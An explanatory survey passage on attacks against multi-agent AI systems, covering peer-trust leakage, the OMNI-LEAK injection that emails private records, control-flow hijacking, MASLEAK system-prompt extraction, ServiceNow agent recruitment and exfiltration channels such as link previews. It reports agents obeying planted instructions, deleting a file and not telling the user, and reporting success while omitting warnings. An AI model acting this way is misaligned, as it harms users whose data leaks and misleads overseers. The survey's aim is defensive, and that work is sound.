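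It is less clear that trust in peers caused this. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that only trust could explain the difference, because they kept the agents' internal structure the same. But the system prompt and the wording of the command also changed. The second agent's system prompt told it that other agents would invoke it to complete specific operations. A developer who writes this gives those agents some right to issue instructions, so a model that obeys them is partly doing what the developer asked. The command also came with urgent demands when it arrived from the user or the document, whereas the first agent could pass it on without them. Since Ye and colleagues' role probes suggest that models rely heavily on style, removing the suspicious language might have been enough to make the second agent obey. To separate these explanations, a user would have to send the same bare command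 to an agent with the same system prompt.

The result for the clinic would be much the same under either explanation. Once the scheduling agent had summarized a stranger's urgent demand for a chart as a routine request, the message would lack the signs that might have led the coordinator to question it.

In tests on three models, Lupinacci and colleagues also replaced the second agent's terminal with a tool meant only to check whether an address was reachable. Commands from users and documents still got through, but those from a peer did not, because the second agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. When the tool was based on a more flexible program that could itself run other commands, the attack through a peer succeeded on all three models. Restricting an agent's tools can therefore stop a command that the agent would otherwise obey, but only if the tools are as limited as they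 look.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents still put this kind of pressure on each other. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, one agent gave another the go-ahead.

### Trust as a dial

An agent can also trust a peer partially, obeying some requests and refusing others. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the amount of trust affects disclosure. One agent, the custodian, holds sensitive information. Another, the seeker, asks for help with a task that may require some of it. For example, a project manager preparing a budget needs the team's total payroll, so a custodian that also lists each person's salary discloses more than the minimum necessary information.

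The researchers wrote 19 scenarios set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a colony on Mars. They ran 1,488 conversations with models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT families and with Llama-3-8B, using three toolkits for connecting agents. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker to low (0.1), default (0.5) or high (0.9).

The over-exposure rate, OER, is the share of conversations in which the custodian's output contained anything beyond the minimum. For a scenario *S* and a trust level *τ*,

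OER(*S*, *τ*) = conversations that went beyond the minimum ÷ all conversations

Authorization drift, AD, measures how much that rate changes with trust. It is the variance of the rate across the three levels, which with equal weights is

AD = ⅓ × Σ (OER at each trust level − mean OER)²

Llama-3-8B had over-exposure rates of 0.05, 0.22 and 0.71, with a mean of about 0.327 and a population variance of 0.0783. The table gives the results for all four models in AgentScope, the study's main toolkit.

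| Model | OER, low trust | OER, default | OER, high trust | AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

Xu and colleagues sometimes describe drift as a slope, which is misleading because drift is a variance and has no direction. In one scenario, the leak rate for DeepSeek agents in the AutoGen toolkit fell from 0.80 to 0.40 as trust rose, yet drift was still positive, at 0.036. The paper also lists LangGraph as the toolkit with the highest drift, 0.0296, but the leak rates it reports for that toolkit (0.261, 0.462 and 0.468) give a drift of only about 0.009. Based on the reported rates, AgentScope was the most sensitive to trust.

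The over-exposure rate covers more than disclosure. Many scenarios involve a password, but in others the custodian decides whether to approve a mining expedition, let a new colleague handle rare plants or believe a false warning about a filter. A high rate in those scenarios means the custodian was too permissive or too trusting, not necessarily that it disclosed private data.

### How much of the rise is built in

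The paper's main claim is that more trust produces more leakage, and its design largely guarantees this result. Xu and colleagues define higher trust as making the custodian less strict about refusing or verifying requests and more detailed in its replies, and both changes naturally increase disclosure.

The scenario prompts have a similar effect. At low trust, the prompt states that the custodian does not trust the seeker at all, sometimes with a reason, such as a colleague's past misuse of medical supplies. At high trust, it states that the custodian trusts the seeker very much. A custodian that treated both seekers identically would arguably be ignoring its instructions, so part of the rise in leakage reflects obedience to the prompt. The authors acknowledge they still need to record refusal strictness and detail separately to confirm what causes the effect.

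This design didn't determine the size of the increase, which ranged from 0.36 for GPT to 0.66 for Llama-3-8B. The default trust level is also informative because its prompts seem to omit any statement about trust. Custodians still shared too much in 22% to 42% of those conversations, which is consistent with the ordinary oversharing in AgentLeak. These figures are rough, since there were about four conversations on average for each combination of scenario, trust level and system.

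A fairer test would keep the custodian's rules fixed and let trust develop from experience. For instance, the seeker could make several reasonable requests before an unreasonable one, and the researchers could compare the custodian's response with that of a custodian meeting the seeker for the first time.

The "paradox" in the title also requires trust to be useful, and the evidence for that is weak. The paper reports that Llama-3-8B's task success rose from 0.05 at low trust to 0.22 by default and 0.71 at high trust. These figures are identical to the model's over-exposure rates. Success and leakage are unlikely to have matched at all three levels, so the paper probably reports leakage figures as task success. Trusting agents may well work together better, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

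### Why impersonation leaked less

Over-exposure averaged 0.20 when the seeker impersonated someone, compared with 0.41 for emergencies and requests outside the usual scope. Xu and colleagues explain that cooperative requests lack the warning signs that make a custodian suspicious of open manipulation. This seems reasonable, and it fits the result that current models resist blatantly dangerous instructions better than mild ones. A coordinator that asks the records agent for a chart so that a patient can be helped sooner might get further than one that claims to be the clinic's director.

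The lower rate may also reflect what the impostors asked for. In the two scenarios where the seeker invents an order from a superior, it asks the custodian to change a code to one the seeker has chosen. The custodian could comply fully without revealing the old code. It would have given away control of the warehouse or the robot, but a measure of disclosed secrets might not include this. In the emergencies, the seeker often needs the secret itself, as when an employee asks for a warehouse password to rescue gold from a fire.

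The warning signs did not protect every model either. With high trust, Llama-3-8B went beyond the minimum in every conversation in both scenarios with an invented order. Several prompts instructed the "friendly" seekers to obtain a password under cover of a game or an offer of help, so the comparison is better evidence about open versus concealed manipulation than about attackers versus honest colleagues.

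### Splitting secrets and adding a guardian

Xu and colleagues tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama-3-8B. The first divides sensitive information among several custodians, so that a seeker needs a minimum number of pieces to reconstruct it. The custodians also check one another's decisions. The second adds a guardian agent, which coaches the custodian on confidentiality and reviews its replies before the custodian sends them. The guardian can allow a reply, shorten it, block it or ask for verification.

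| Model and defence | OER, low trust | OER, default | OER, high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, no defence | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek, split secrets | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, guardian | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, split secrets | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B, guardian | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both defences reduced leakage considerably at high trust, roughly halving it for Llama-3-8B. At low trust, splitting secrets increased leakage for both models and tripled Llama-3-8B's rate. The authors attribute this to the additional messages between custodians, which contain no personal information but still count as slight exposure under their strict measure. If so, some of the increase comes from the scoring, and the real benefit at high trust may be greater than the table shows. The guardian slightly lowered DeepSeek's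 rate at low trust but nearly doubled Llama-3-8B's. At the default trust level, neither defence reduced leakage for Llama-3-8B.

Splitting a secret between agents works better for a password than for Ms Marques's chart, because half a password is of little use to a thief, but half the chart might include her diagnosis. The clinic could still benefit from keeping contact details and medical notes with separate agents, since a seeker that persuaded one agent would get only what that agent held.

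The guardian's instructions require at least two independent checks before a sensitive operation. The agents in this experiment had no tools or network access, so the guardian could only question the seeker or become stricter. In effect, it partly lowered the level of trust again. The study can't show how many legitimate requests the defences blocked because it lacks a sound measure of task success. Xu and colleagues recommend using both defences together, although they tested each one alone. Even with both, a model still decides how far to trust another agent, whereas a mandatory access rule would limit what that agent can obtain, however persuasive it is.

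## How one injected instruction moves data through several agents

Even a mandatory access rule has to give authorised people access, and an attacker can wait for one of them. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system with such a rule and extracted private records from it with one piece of planted text.

The system has an orchestrator and two other agents. A database agent turns plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and a notification agent writes and sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one, which contains employees' Social Security numbers. If the user doesn't have access to the private table, the database agent can't read it or find out that it exists. An attacker without access therefore can't get the private data by prompting the system directly, so the attack has to run while someone with access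 is using the system.

### From a public table to an outside inbox

The attacker first writes instructions into the public table's field for an employee's department. Naik and colleagues don't specify how. The attacker might be a junior employee who can add rows, or a customer whose complaint the company's software automatically records.

The attack begins when a privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent looks up the answer, reads the planted text along with it, and runs a second query that retrieves every Social Security number. It returns the numbers to the orchestrator and suggests sending them to a particular address. The orchestrator gives that task to the notification agent, which sends the email.

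| Step | Permission that was valid | Judgement that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes to the public table | The attacker may add or edit entries | Nobody checks that a department name is a department name |
| Privileged user asks about a department | The user may read both tables | The user makes no mistake, but the system opens the private table for a question that needs only the public one |
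| Database agent fetches the private records | It has the user's access | It treats text in a table as an instruction |
| Orchestrator accepts the reply as a next step | It may give tasks to either agent | It lets the database agent decide what happens next, although the user asked for nothing of the kind |
| Notification agent sends the email | It may write to any address | It has almost nothing to judge by, since it receives a task and not the user's question |

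The access rule worked as intended throughout. The database agent's error is source confusion, while the orchestrator's is closer to misplaced authority, because it knows which agent sent the reply and follows it anyway. The notification agent is a confused deputy, and it has little chance of avoiding this because each helper in this design works without knowing that the others exist. Naik and colleagues describe this isolation as a limit on the damage a compromised helper can do, but it also means the notification agent lacks the information it would need to refuse.

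It would be somewhat harder to steal data from the clinic than from the system in OMNI-LEAK. There, one agent reads both the planted text and the private records, so the orchestrator has to make only one bad decision. The clinic's coordinator would have to make two, because the agent that reads strangers' notes cannot open charts.

### How often the theft succeeded

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one of which assumes that the attacker knows the table and column names. They ran each version ten times with every combination of five harmless questions and three databases (5, 20 and 100 rows per table), for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the right numbers reached the attacker's address.

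The table gives the average number of questions per theft for the small, medium and large database, in that order.

| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23, 17, 18 | 42, 34, 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17, 17, 9 | 18, 20, 14 |
| o4-mini | 500, no thefts, no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

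A few figures differ elsewhere in the paper (GPT-4.1-mini's figure of 9 appears as 13 in another table), but not enough to change the ranking. The most persuasive kind of attack varied by model. The ability to reason before answering doesn't explain which models resisted, as the results for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 show.

The size of the database had no consistent effect on theft, but it did affect how well the system answered the user. With GPT-4.1, the large database and an attacker who knew the layout, the share of correct answers fell from 92% without an attack to 62% with one. Wrong answers can reveal the attack, because a user who asks for a department and gets a strange reply may well report it.

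All five models date from 2025. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a paper on defences, rebuilt the test with newly written attacks because Naik and colleagues had released neither code nor data at the time. The rebuilt test can show whether a defence stops this kind of theft, but it can't confirm the original rates.

### Small chances and many questions

An attacker has to plant the text only once, and every relevant question afterwards is another chance. If each question leads to a theft with probability *p*, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least one theft in *n* questions is

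P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the success rate is one in 500, an attacker who asks 500 questions has a chance of 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. GPT-4.1-mini's rate on the two smaller databases is one in seven when the attacker doesn't know the layout. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or about 79%, with ten questions and about 95% with twenty.

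Naik and colleagues estimate that an attack that succeeds on one question in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that everybody asks one question a day, which is modest, and that everybody may read the private table, though only questions from users with that access count. All five test questions were also about departments, the field that contained the planted text. If only one question in twenty were about that field, the chance of a leak over 500 questions would be about 5% instead of 63%.

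The figure of one in 500 is uncertain because it comes from a single theft in one group of 500 runs with o4-mini. The model's other 2,500 runs produced none. Pooling all 3,000 runs would lower the rate to one in 3,000 and the chance of at least one theft over 500 questions to about 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 had no thefts in 3,000 runs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,000 for these attacks.

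The formula's weakest assumption is that the outcome of each question is independent of the others, because the planted text stays the same from one question to the next. Suppose half of all attacks worked two times in seven and the other half never worked. The average would still be one in seven, but an attacker who planted one randomly chosen text would have only a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten questions. Success rates did vary by type of attack. On GPT-4.1, when the attacker knew the layout, demands for a fixed output format never worked, while the other types worked between once in 9 and once in 25 questions. The formula therefore gives only a rough idea of how quickly risk accumulates and can't be used to forecast the risk for a particular company.

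### The same records through another exit

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record applies only to email. Naik and colleagues also tested two systems without a notification agent, one with a database agent on its own and the other with a database agent under an orchestrator. In both, the planted instruction was to put the private numbers in the public table, where the attacker could read them.

When the attacker knew the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 copied the numbers once in every 9 to 15 questions, about as often as GPT-4.1 (once in every 8 to 12). When the attacker did not know the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 never copied them while working alone, but did so once in every 78 to 500 questions under an orchestrator.

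According to the logs, the model's database agent described the planted entry as malicious and ignored it in the email version, but in one of the public-table runs it treated similar text as a genuine obstacle and tried a simpler query. Naik and colleagues hypothesise that safety training had taught the model to recognise phishing, where a suspicious email address is a familiar sign. The difference fits attack memorisation better than role perception, which should have stopped both versions.

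The public-table runs also weaken the paper's conclusion that hiding the database's layout adds little protection. That conclusion holds for GPT-4.1-mini and, on the two smaller databases, for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the exit is email. With the public table as the exit and an orchestrator in place, hiding the layout didn't prevent the thefts, but each one took several times as many questions. With GPT-4.1, each theft took 8 to 10 questions if the attacker knew the layout and 42 to 63 otherwise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took 3 to 4 if the attacker knew the layout and 24 to 62 otherwise.

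### Warning signs that disappear on the way

Naik and colleagues combined their most resistant model with their most vulnerable one to find out which agent's resistance mattered most. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other positions, a theft took 6 to 16 questions on average, compared with 4 to 9 when GPT-4.1-mini filled every position, so the stronger orchestrator helped only a little. With GPT-4.1-mini as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 in the other positions, the attack succeeded once in 84 questions in one condition, once in 250 in another, and never in the remaining four.

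The paper attributes the difference to paraphrasing. GPT-4.1-mini followed the planted instructions and then reported to the orchestrator in its own words, which obscured the attacker's intent. Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised the original text as an attack, but here it received GPT-4.1-mini's summary, which contained nothing obviously wrong.

This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The weaker agent also fetched the private numbers, which was part of the theft, and it would have done so even if it had then quoted the planted text word for word. Showing the orchestrator the original text beside the summary would separate the two effects.

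*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (November 2026) comes close to that test with newer models, although it concerns false information rather than theft. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completely rejected a fabricated claim when a peer sent it as a message, but adopted it when it came back as the result of a search they had delegated to a sub-agent. The weaker the sub-agent, the more often the orchestrator erred. When the two were equally capable, the effect almost vanished, apart from 6 cases in 180 with a pair of GPT-5.5 agents.

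The same study varied what the orchestrator could see. Capable models resisted a fixed false claim if either its source or the reasoning behind it remained visible, whereas weaker models accepted it regardless. Because a summary can easily omit both, this result supports the explanation by paraphrase, at least for factual claims. A request to send data somewhere might still look suspicious for other reasons.

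The scheduling agent reads notes written by strangers, which could contain injected instructions. A clinic may still run it on a cheap model to save money, because reading a calendar seems like a simple job.

Warnings can be lost between agents even when no agent rewords them. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe several runs in which a coding agent recognised that a program was malicious and wrote warnings into it. The agent then reported success to its orchestrator without mentioning the warnings, and the orchestrator had the program run. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the agent that reads files wrote one instead. It included a comment saying that nobody should execute the program, but a third agent executed it.

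### Hijacked control flow

Triedman and colleagues call their attack control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a system calls its agents. In most of these systems, the orchestrator decides that order as work proceeds, partly from status reports and error messages. The attacker imitates one of these messages in a file or web page, describing an error that only some further action can fix. When a user asks for the contents, the agent that opens the file or page accurately relays the message. The orchestrator then tries to solve the problem, as it should, by calling the agent that can run code.

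The tests covered three toolkits, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5). Malicious web pages got the systems to run the attacker's program in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the toolkit and how it chose the next agent. These averages look too low, because a plain average of the paper's per-model figures would range from about 48% to 77%. Three existing templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of attempts. When a user asked directly for such a program to be run, GPT-4o never ran it and refused 72% of the time.

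In their account, ordinary injection tries to make one agent abandon its task, while hijacking leaves the agents doing their jobs and corrupts the information the system uses to coordinate them. By the time the attacker's request reaches the agent that can cause harm, it looks like output from another trusted agent. Safety training in each agent may not help, because no agent sees the whole plan.

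This explains the mechanism well, but the gap in success rates probably exaggerates the difference between hijacking and ordinary injection. Triedman and colleagues adapted their hijacking text to each toolkit, while the ordinary injections were general templates from earlier work. Hijacking also worked in 58% of attempts on an AutoGen system that calls its agents in a fixed order. That system had no orchestrator choosing the next agent, so the agents themselves must have acted on the fake error. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* treats the attack as a variant of prompt injection aimed at control flow, which seems the better description.

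Most of these tests ended in code execution rather than data theft. To test theft, Triedman and colleagues used CrewAI and planted instructions to compile a profile of the user from other data sources, write a script to submit the profile, and then submit it.

| Orchestrator | Other agents | Theft through a local file | Theft through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 18% |
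| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 3% |

Data theft was more common with the stronger orchestrator, whichever models the other agents ran on. Triedman and colleagues think this is because the stronger orchestrator was better at completing multi-step tasks. Weaker helper agents made theft through a local file easier but theft through a web page harder, so the weakest agent does not always set the level of risk. A weak agent can also be not capable enough to finish the attack.

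Paul and Nandy found that attacks through the orchestrator of their system for financial filings succeeded 28% of the time. In one example, the attack makes the orchestrator send compliance-sensitive work to an agent without the relevant safeguards. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded slightly more often, but Paul and Nandy consider orchestrator attacks the most damaging because one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail.

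Better models don't necessarily prevent this attack, because the software that connects them can present an injected instruction as a user's request. *When Context Gets Root* gave GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, a repository containing a request to start a server that would let an outsider run commands. The main agent inspected the server, recognised the danger and refused. When the planted text instead asked the main agent to delegate the job, it did, and a subagent running the same model started the server. Codex had passed the task to the subagent as a user message, so the outsider's request carried the user's tag and the subagent did not confuse the roles.

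The study reproduced the attack on six coding agents and achieved all 13 attack goals on each, including breaches of confidentiality. Once a planted request had become a user message, it succeeded 97.3% of the time on average. That figure does not measure how often an agent would pass the request on, which is the step where the main agent could still stop it.

Asking another agent to check the work may not help either. In one run described in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator running on MiniMax-M3 had an agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to delete a file. The agent deleted the file and returned a good summary. A second agent, assigned to verify the summary, fetched the same page and obeyed the same command. The orchestrator accepted both answers and didn't tell the user about the deletion. This is a single case, but any checker that reads the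 attacker's text is exposed to the same attack.

### What the shape of the system changes

Trail of Bits, a security company, built small multi-agent systems with Google's Agent Development Kit to show which features make hijacking worse. The company gives no success rates, so the examples show what can happen but not how often.

An injected instruction can be stored in an agent's memory and take effect later. In one demonstration, a malicious page gets a web-browsing agent to save a false user preference, and nothing else happens on that visit. When the user later asks about an unrelated page, the false preference leads the agent to pass any code it finds there to another agent, which runs it. The clinic's calendar could accidentally serve as this kind of memory, because a stranger's note stays attached to a day and the scheduling agent may not read it until weeks later.

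Another demonstration combines Willison's three conditions for data theft across two agents. The browsing agent picks up a false preference from one page, then loads medical records from another. A third page contains an unfinished program. The browsing agent completes it with the records and passes it to the agent that runs code. That agent runs the program, which sends the records out. Running the code in an isolated environment would protect the user's computer but not the records, because the program already contains them.

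Loops between agents let an attack build on its own results. In a third demonstration, the agent that runs code can also create web pages that the browsing agent can read. The attacker's first page causes the system to produce a second one, which the browsing agent reads as ordinary web content. Trail of Bits also placed a security check on the browsing agent alone, but it did not catch planted text that arrived by another route.

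It argues that each additional agent usually brings more uncertainty rather than more robustness. Naik and colleagues' results support this only in part. Their cleanest comparison is between a database agent working alone and the same agent under an orchestrator, because the attacker was trying to copy records into the public table in both cases. When the attacker didn't know the layout, adding the orchestrator reduced the number of questions per theft from 167–250 to 42–63 for GPT-4.1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the range rose from 23–39 to 24–62. Adding a calendar agent and a report-writing agent to the email system had no consistent effect, possibly because neither gave the attacker a new source of data or a better way to get data out.

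### Stealing the system's own design

An attacker who knows how a system is built can write more effective planted text, so commercial developers tend to show users only the first agent's input and the last agent's output. In *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover everything in between through that public interface. Their attack, MASLEAK, lets an ordinary user extract the material in the system's answer, without a privileged victim or a separate destination for the stolen data.

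The targets are each agent's system prompt, task instructions and tools, as well as the number of agents and the connections between them. For any one agent, the attack has to succeed at three things:

P(extraction) = P(the query reaches the agent) × P(the agent discloses) × P(the disclosure survives to the final answer)

If each of these had a probability of 0.9, the attack would work about 73% of the time. Methods designed for single agents deal only with disclosure. MASLEAK's queries also ask every agent to pass on the query itself and whatever the previous agents revealed, much as Lee and Tiwari's self-copying injection did.

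Wang and colleagues generated 810 systems for software, finance and medicine, with three to six agents each, and usually needed fewer than ten queries per system. They averaged seven measures of accuracy into one score, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The scores ranged from 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.82 for GPT-4o, with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B in between. In a smaller comparison, MASLEAK scored 0.74 and the best of four older methods scored 0.09. MASLEAK could nearly always count the agents, but identifying their tools was much harder. The abstract gives a success rate of 87% for prompts and instructions, but this matches GPT-4o's average score for how similar the recovered text was to the original and is not the share of attacks that worked.

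The arrangement of the agents mattered more here than in Naik and colleagues' tests. With GPT-4o, chains scored 0.90 to 0.94 and fully connected systems 0.88 to 0.91, compared with 0.67 to 0.74 for trees and random arrangements. Disclosures can follow only one path in a chain but many in a fully connected system. Telling the agents to refuse such requests reduced the average score only from 0.74 to 0.70.

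The paper also reports scores of 0.79 on CrewAI and 0.81 on Coze, a commercial platform, under the heading of real-world applications. The ten CrewAI systems were public examples that the researchers ran on their own machines, and doctoral students built the ten Coze systems for the study. The tests show that the attack works on real platforms, but they did not expose anyone's trade secrets.

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reached a similar result through ordinary conversation with a sample application on Bedrock, Amazon's service for building agents. The application had a supervisor and three specialised agents that gave advice on energy use. The supervisor was instructed not to reveal the other agents, but it described what each one did, which was enough for the researchers to address them individually. The researchers obtained paraphrases of one agent's instructions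 and descriptions of another's tools, and got an agent to open a fraudulent ticket requesting a refund. They worked in their own accounts, with Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks switched off. All the attacks failed with the filter on, and the researchers found no flaw in Bedrock itself.

A list of tools is less sensitive than a patient's chart, and some developers might not mind if it became public, but the danger is that it makes further attacks possible. Wang and colleagues suggest that MASLEAK could prepare the way for attacks on a system's users, but they did not test this. Naik and colleagues' figures are the best available indication of how much such preparation helps, since knowing the layout made some thefts several times more frequent. MASLEAK does not target table names, though prompts and tool descriptions may contain them.

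### Agents that recruit other agents in products

The closest match to OMNI-LEAK in a commercial product involves Now Assist, made by ServiceNow, whose software runs many companies' support desks. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that AppOmni, a security company, had found that Now Assist agents could recruit one another on behalf of a stranger. By default, Now Assist puts agents that share a chat channel into the same team and makes them discoverable. If one agent can't complete a task, the platform looks for another that can.

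Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created an account that could open support tickets but not read other people's. He opened a ticket and used its description to ask for the contents of a restricted ticket. When an administrator had an agent categorise the new ticket, that agent read the request but could not carry it out. The platform found a second agent that could read and edit records, and this agent copied the restricted text into Costello's ticket, where his account could read it.

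| | OMNI-LEAK | ServiceNow test |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker writes | A field in a public table | The description of a support ticket |
| Whose access the agents use | The privileged user's | The administrator's |
| How the second agent gets involved | The orchestrator accepts a suggested next step | The platform searches for an agent with the right tools |
| How the data gets out | An email | The attacker's own ticket |

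ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests Costello emailed the contents of records to an outside address and gave a malicious account administrator's rights. The attack works only if the agents' tools run without asking the user for approval. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello found that more alarming than a bug, and he has a point, because a company that had left the default settings alone could not expect an update to fix it. (AppOmni sells a product that watches for such attacks, but ServiceNow's reply confirms the main facts.)

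Agents can also help each other without exchanging messages. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes a compromised coding agent that rewrites the settings of another agent on the same computer, giving the second agent abilities the user never granted. Willison (2025) gave GitHub Copilot and Claude Code as an example of a pair at risk, and noted that well-designed agents can no longer edit their own settings but a second agent can still edit them. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found the same technique independently and reported in March 2026 that it still worked. A monitor that read only the messages between agents would miss this attack, because the agents communicate through a settings file.

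All of these product cases are demonstrations. Costello controlled the account that received the restricted text, and Unit 42 attacked an application it had set up itself. The cases show that products contain the parts needed for such an attack, often switched on by default, but not how many attackers have used them. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, agents did work together to take data from another company, but no outsider had planted an instruction for them to follow.

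## How the data leaves the system

In OMNI-LEAK the stolen data left by email, and in the ServiceNow test it left through the attacker's own support ticket. Before that, the data had only moved between the victim's agents, so the attacker had not yet obtained it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) recommends restricting agents' access either to sensitive files or to the channels that can send data out of the system. A clinic's agents would be of little use if they could not open patient charts, so the clinic has to control the channels.

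### Where the sinks are

Email is the clinic's only sink at present, but small changes would add others.

| Sink | Who receives the data | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Whoever owns the address | The messaging agent has this sink |
| Web request | The owner of the requested site | None, unless an agent gains the ability to open links |
| Search query | The search company, and possibly the sites it contacts | None, unless the records agent starts looking up drugs online |
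| Tool argument | Whoever runs the tool | None while the clinic runs its own calendar, but an outside booking service would receive every entry |
| Public record | Anyone who can read the table, ticket or dataset | None, because strangers can write calendar notes but not read them |
| Log | Anyone who can read the stored messages | None, unless an outside company stores the logs |
| Memory read later | Whoever uses the same memory afterwards | None, unless another practice's agents share it |

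An agent can send data out of the system by opening a web page, which is easy to overlook because opening a page seems only to bring data in. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can contain data as well as a destination. The site receives whatever the agent writes into the address and commonly logs it. This can happen in the background, when the agent loads an image or previews a link.

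Software around the agents can let data out in ways their designers didn't plan. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message. If an agent's reply contains a link with private data in its address, the app sends that data to the linked site before anybody clicks. The clinic's coordinator has no tools, but it could leak a diagnosis this way if the receptionist talked to it through such an app.

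### Requests behind a normal answer

Many assistants automatically fetch any page a user mentions and add its title, description and text to the model's context. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious page could use this to steal secrets. A user asked an agent to summarize the page. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024. It had a tool for making web requests, and its context contained private data such as an access key. The researchers also ran the attacker's server, so they could count the requests that arrived instead of judging the attack by the agent's answer.

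At least one request reached the server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), compared with none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked normal, so someone checking only the answers would have missed nearly all of them.

The 88% counts requests, not complete secrets. In half the runs, the planted text asked for the secret in a single request, and the first request contained it 97% of the time. In the other half, it asked the agent to spread the secret over several requests. Some request arrived in 77% of those runs, but the first one contained recognisable private data in only 26%. (The paper gives a lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests together, which is impossible because they include the first.)

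Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | A request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Stricter prompt and tags | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
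| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

The list of approved domains gives the clearest result, because the attack fooled the agent every time and still no data got out. The last two rows are harder to believe, since those filters check an address the model has already written and should not affect how often it tries to send data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when such monitoring is active, but they don't explain how it could detect the monitoring. Something else probably differed between the runs.

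Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, hid instructions in a web page to steal a fictional project's budget from a company's knowledge base. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker. The attacks succeeded 72.4% of the time on Grok 4 and never on GPT-5-nano or gpt-oss-120b. Model size explained little of this variation, since attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time on Llama 4 Maverick and only 0.1% on the similarly large Hermes 4 405B. Although the title refers to search tools, the tool in this study opened pages at addresses the agent supplied, so the data left in a web request. A true search query would go to the search company, and the attacker would still need a way to read it.

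A model that resists obvious attacks can still leak data when the attack is disguised. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that GPT-4o resisted all ten kinds of plainly worded attack, but when the same leak was presented as a routine technical step, the strongest wordings succeeded 100% of the time. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, and the researchers could not determine why. Newer models do better on some tests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in one public benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts.

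Lan and colleagues monitored the network, which only whoever runs it can do. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in which a malicious email led the agent to send an employee's name and address to an outside site. According to the researchers who found it, the attack left no network evidence that a business customer could have seen.

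### A tool whose owner reads the arguments

To use a tool, an agent fills in arguments, such as a name and date for a calendar, and whoever runs the tool receives them. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a malicious tool in a public directory and waits for people to install it. The attacker cannot see a victim's conversation and does not need to know which model the victim uses, but can practise on a private copy of the same agent software.

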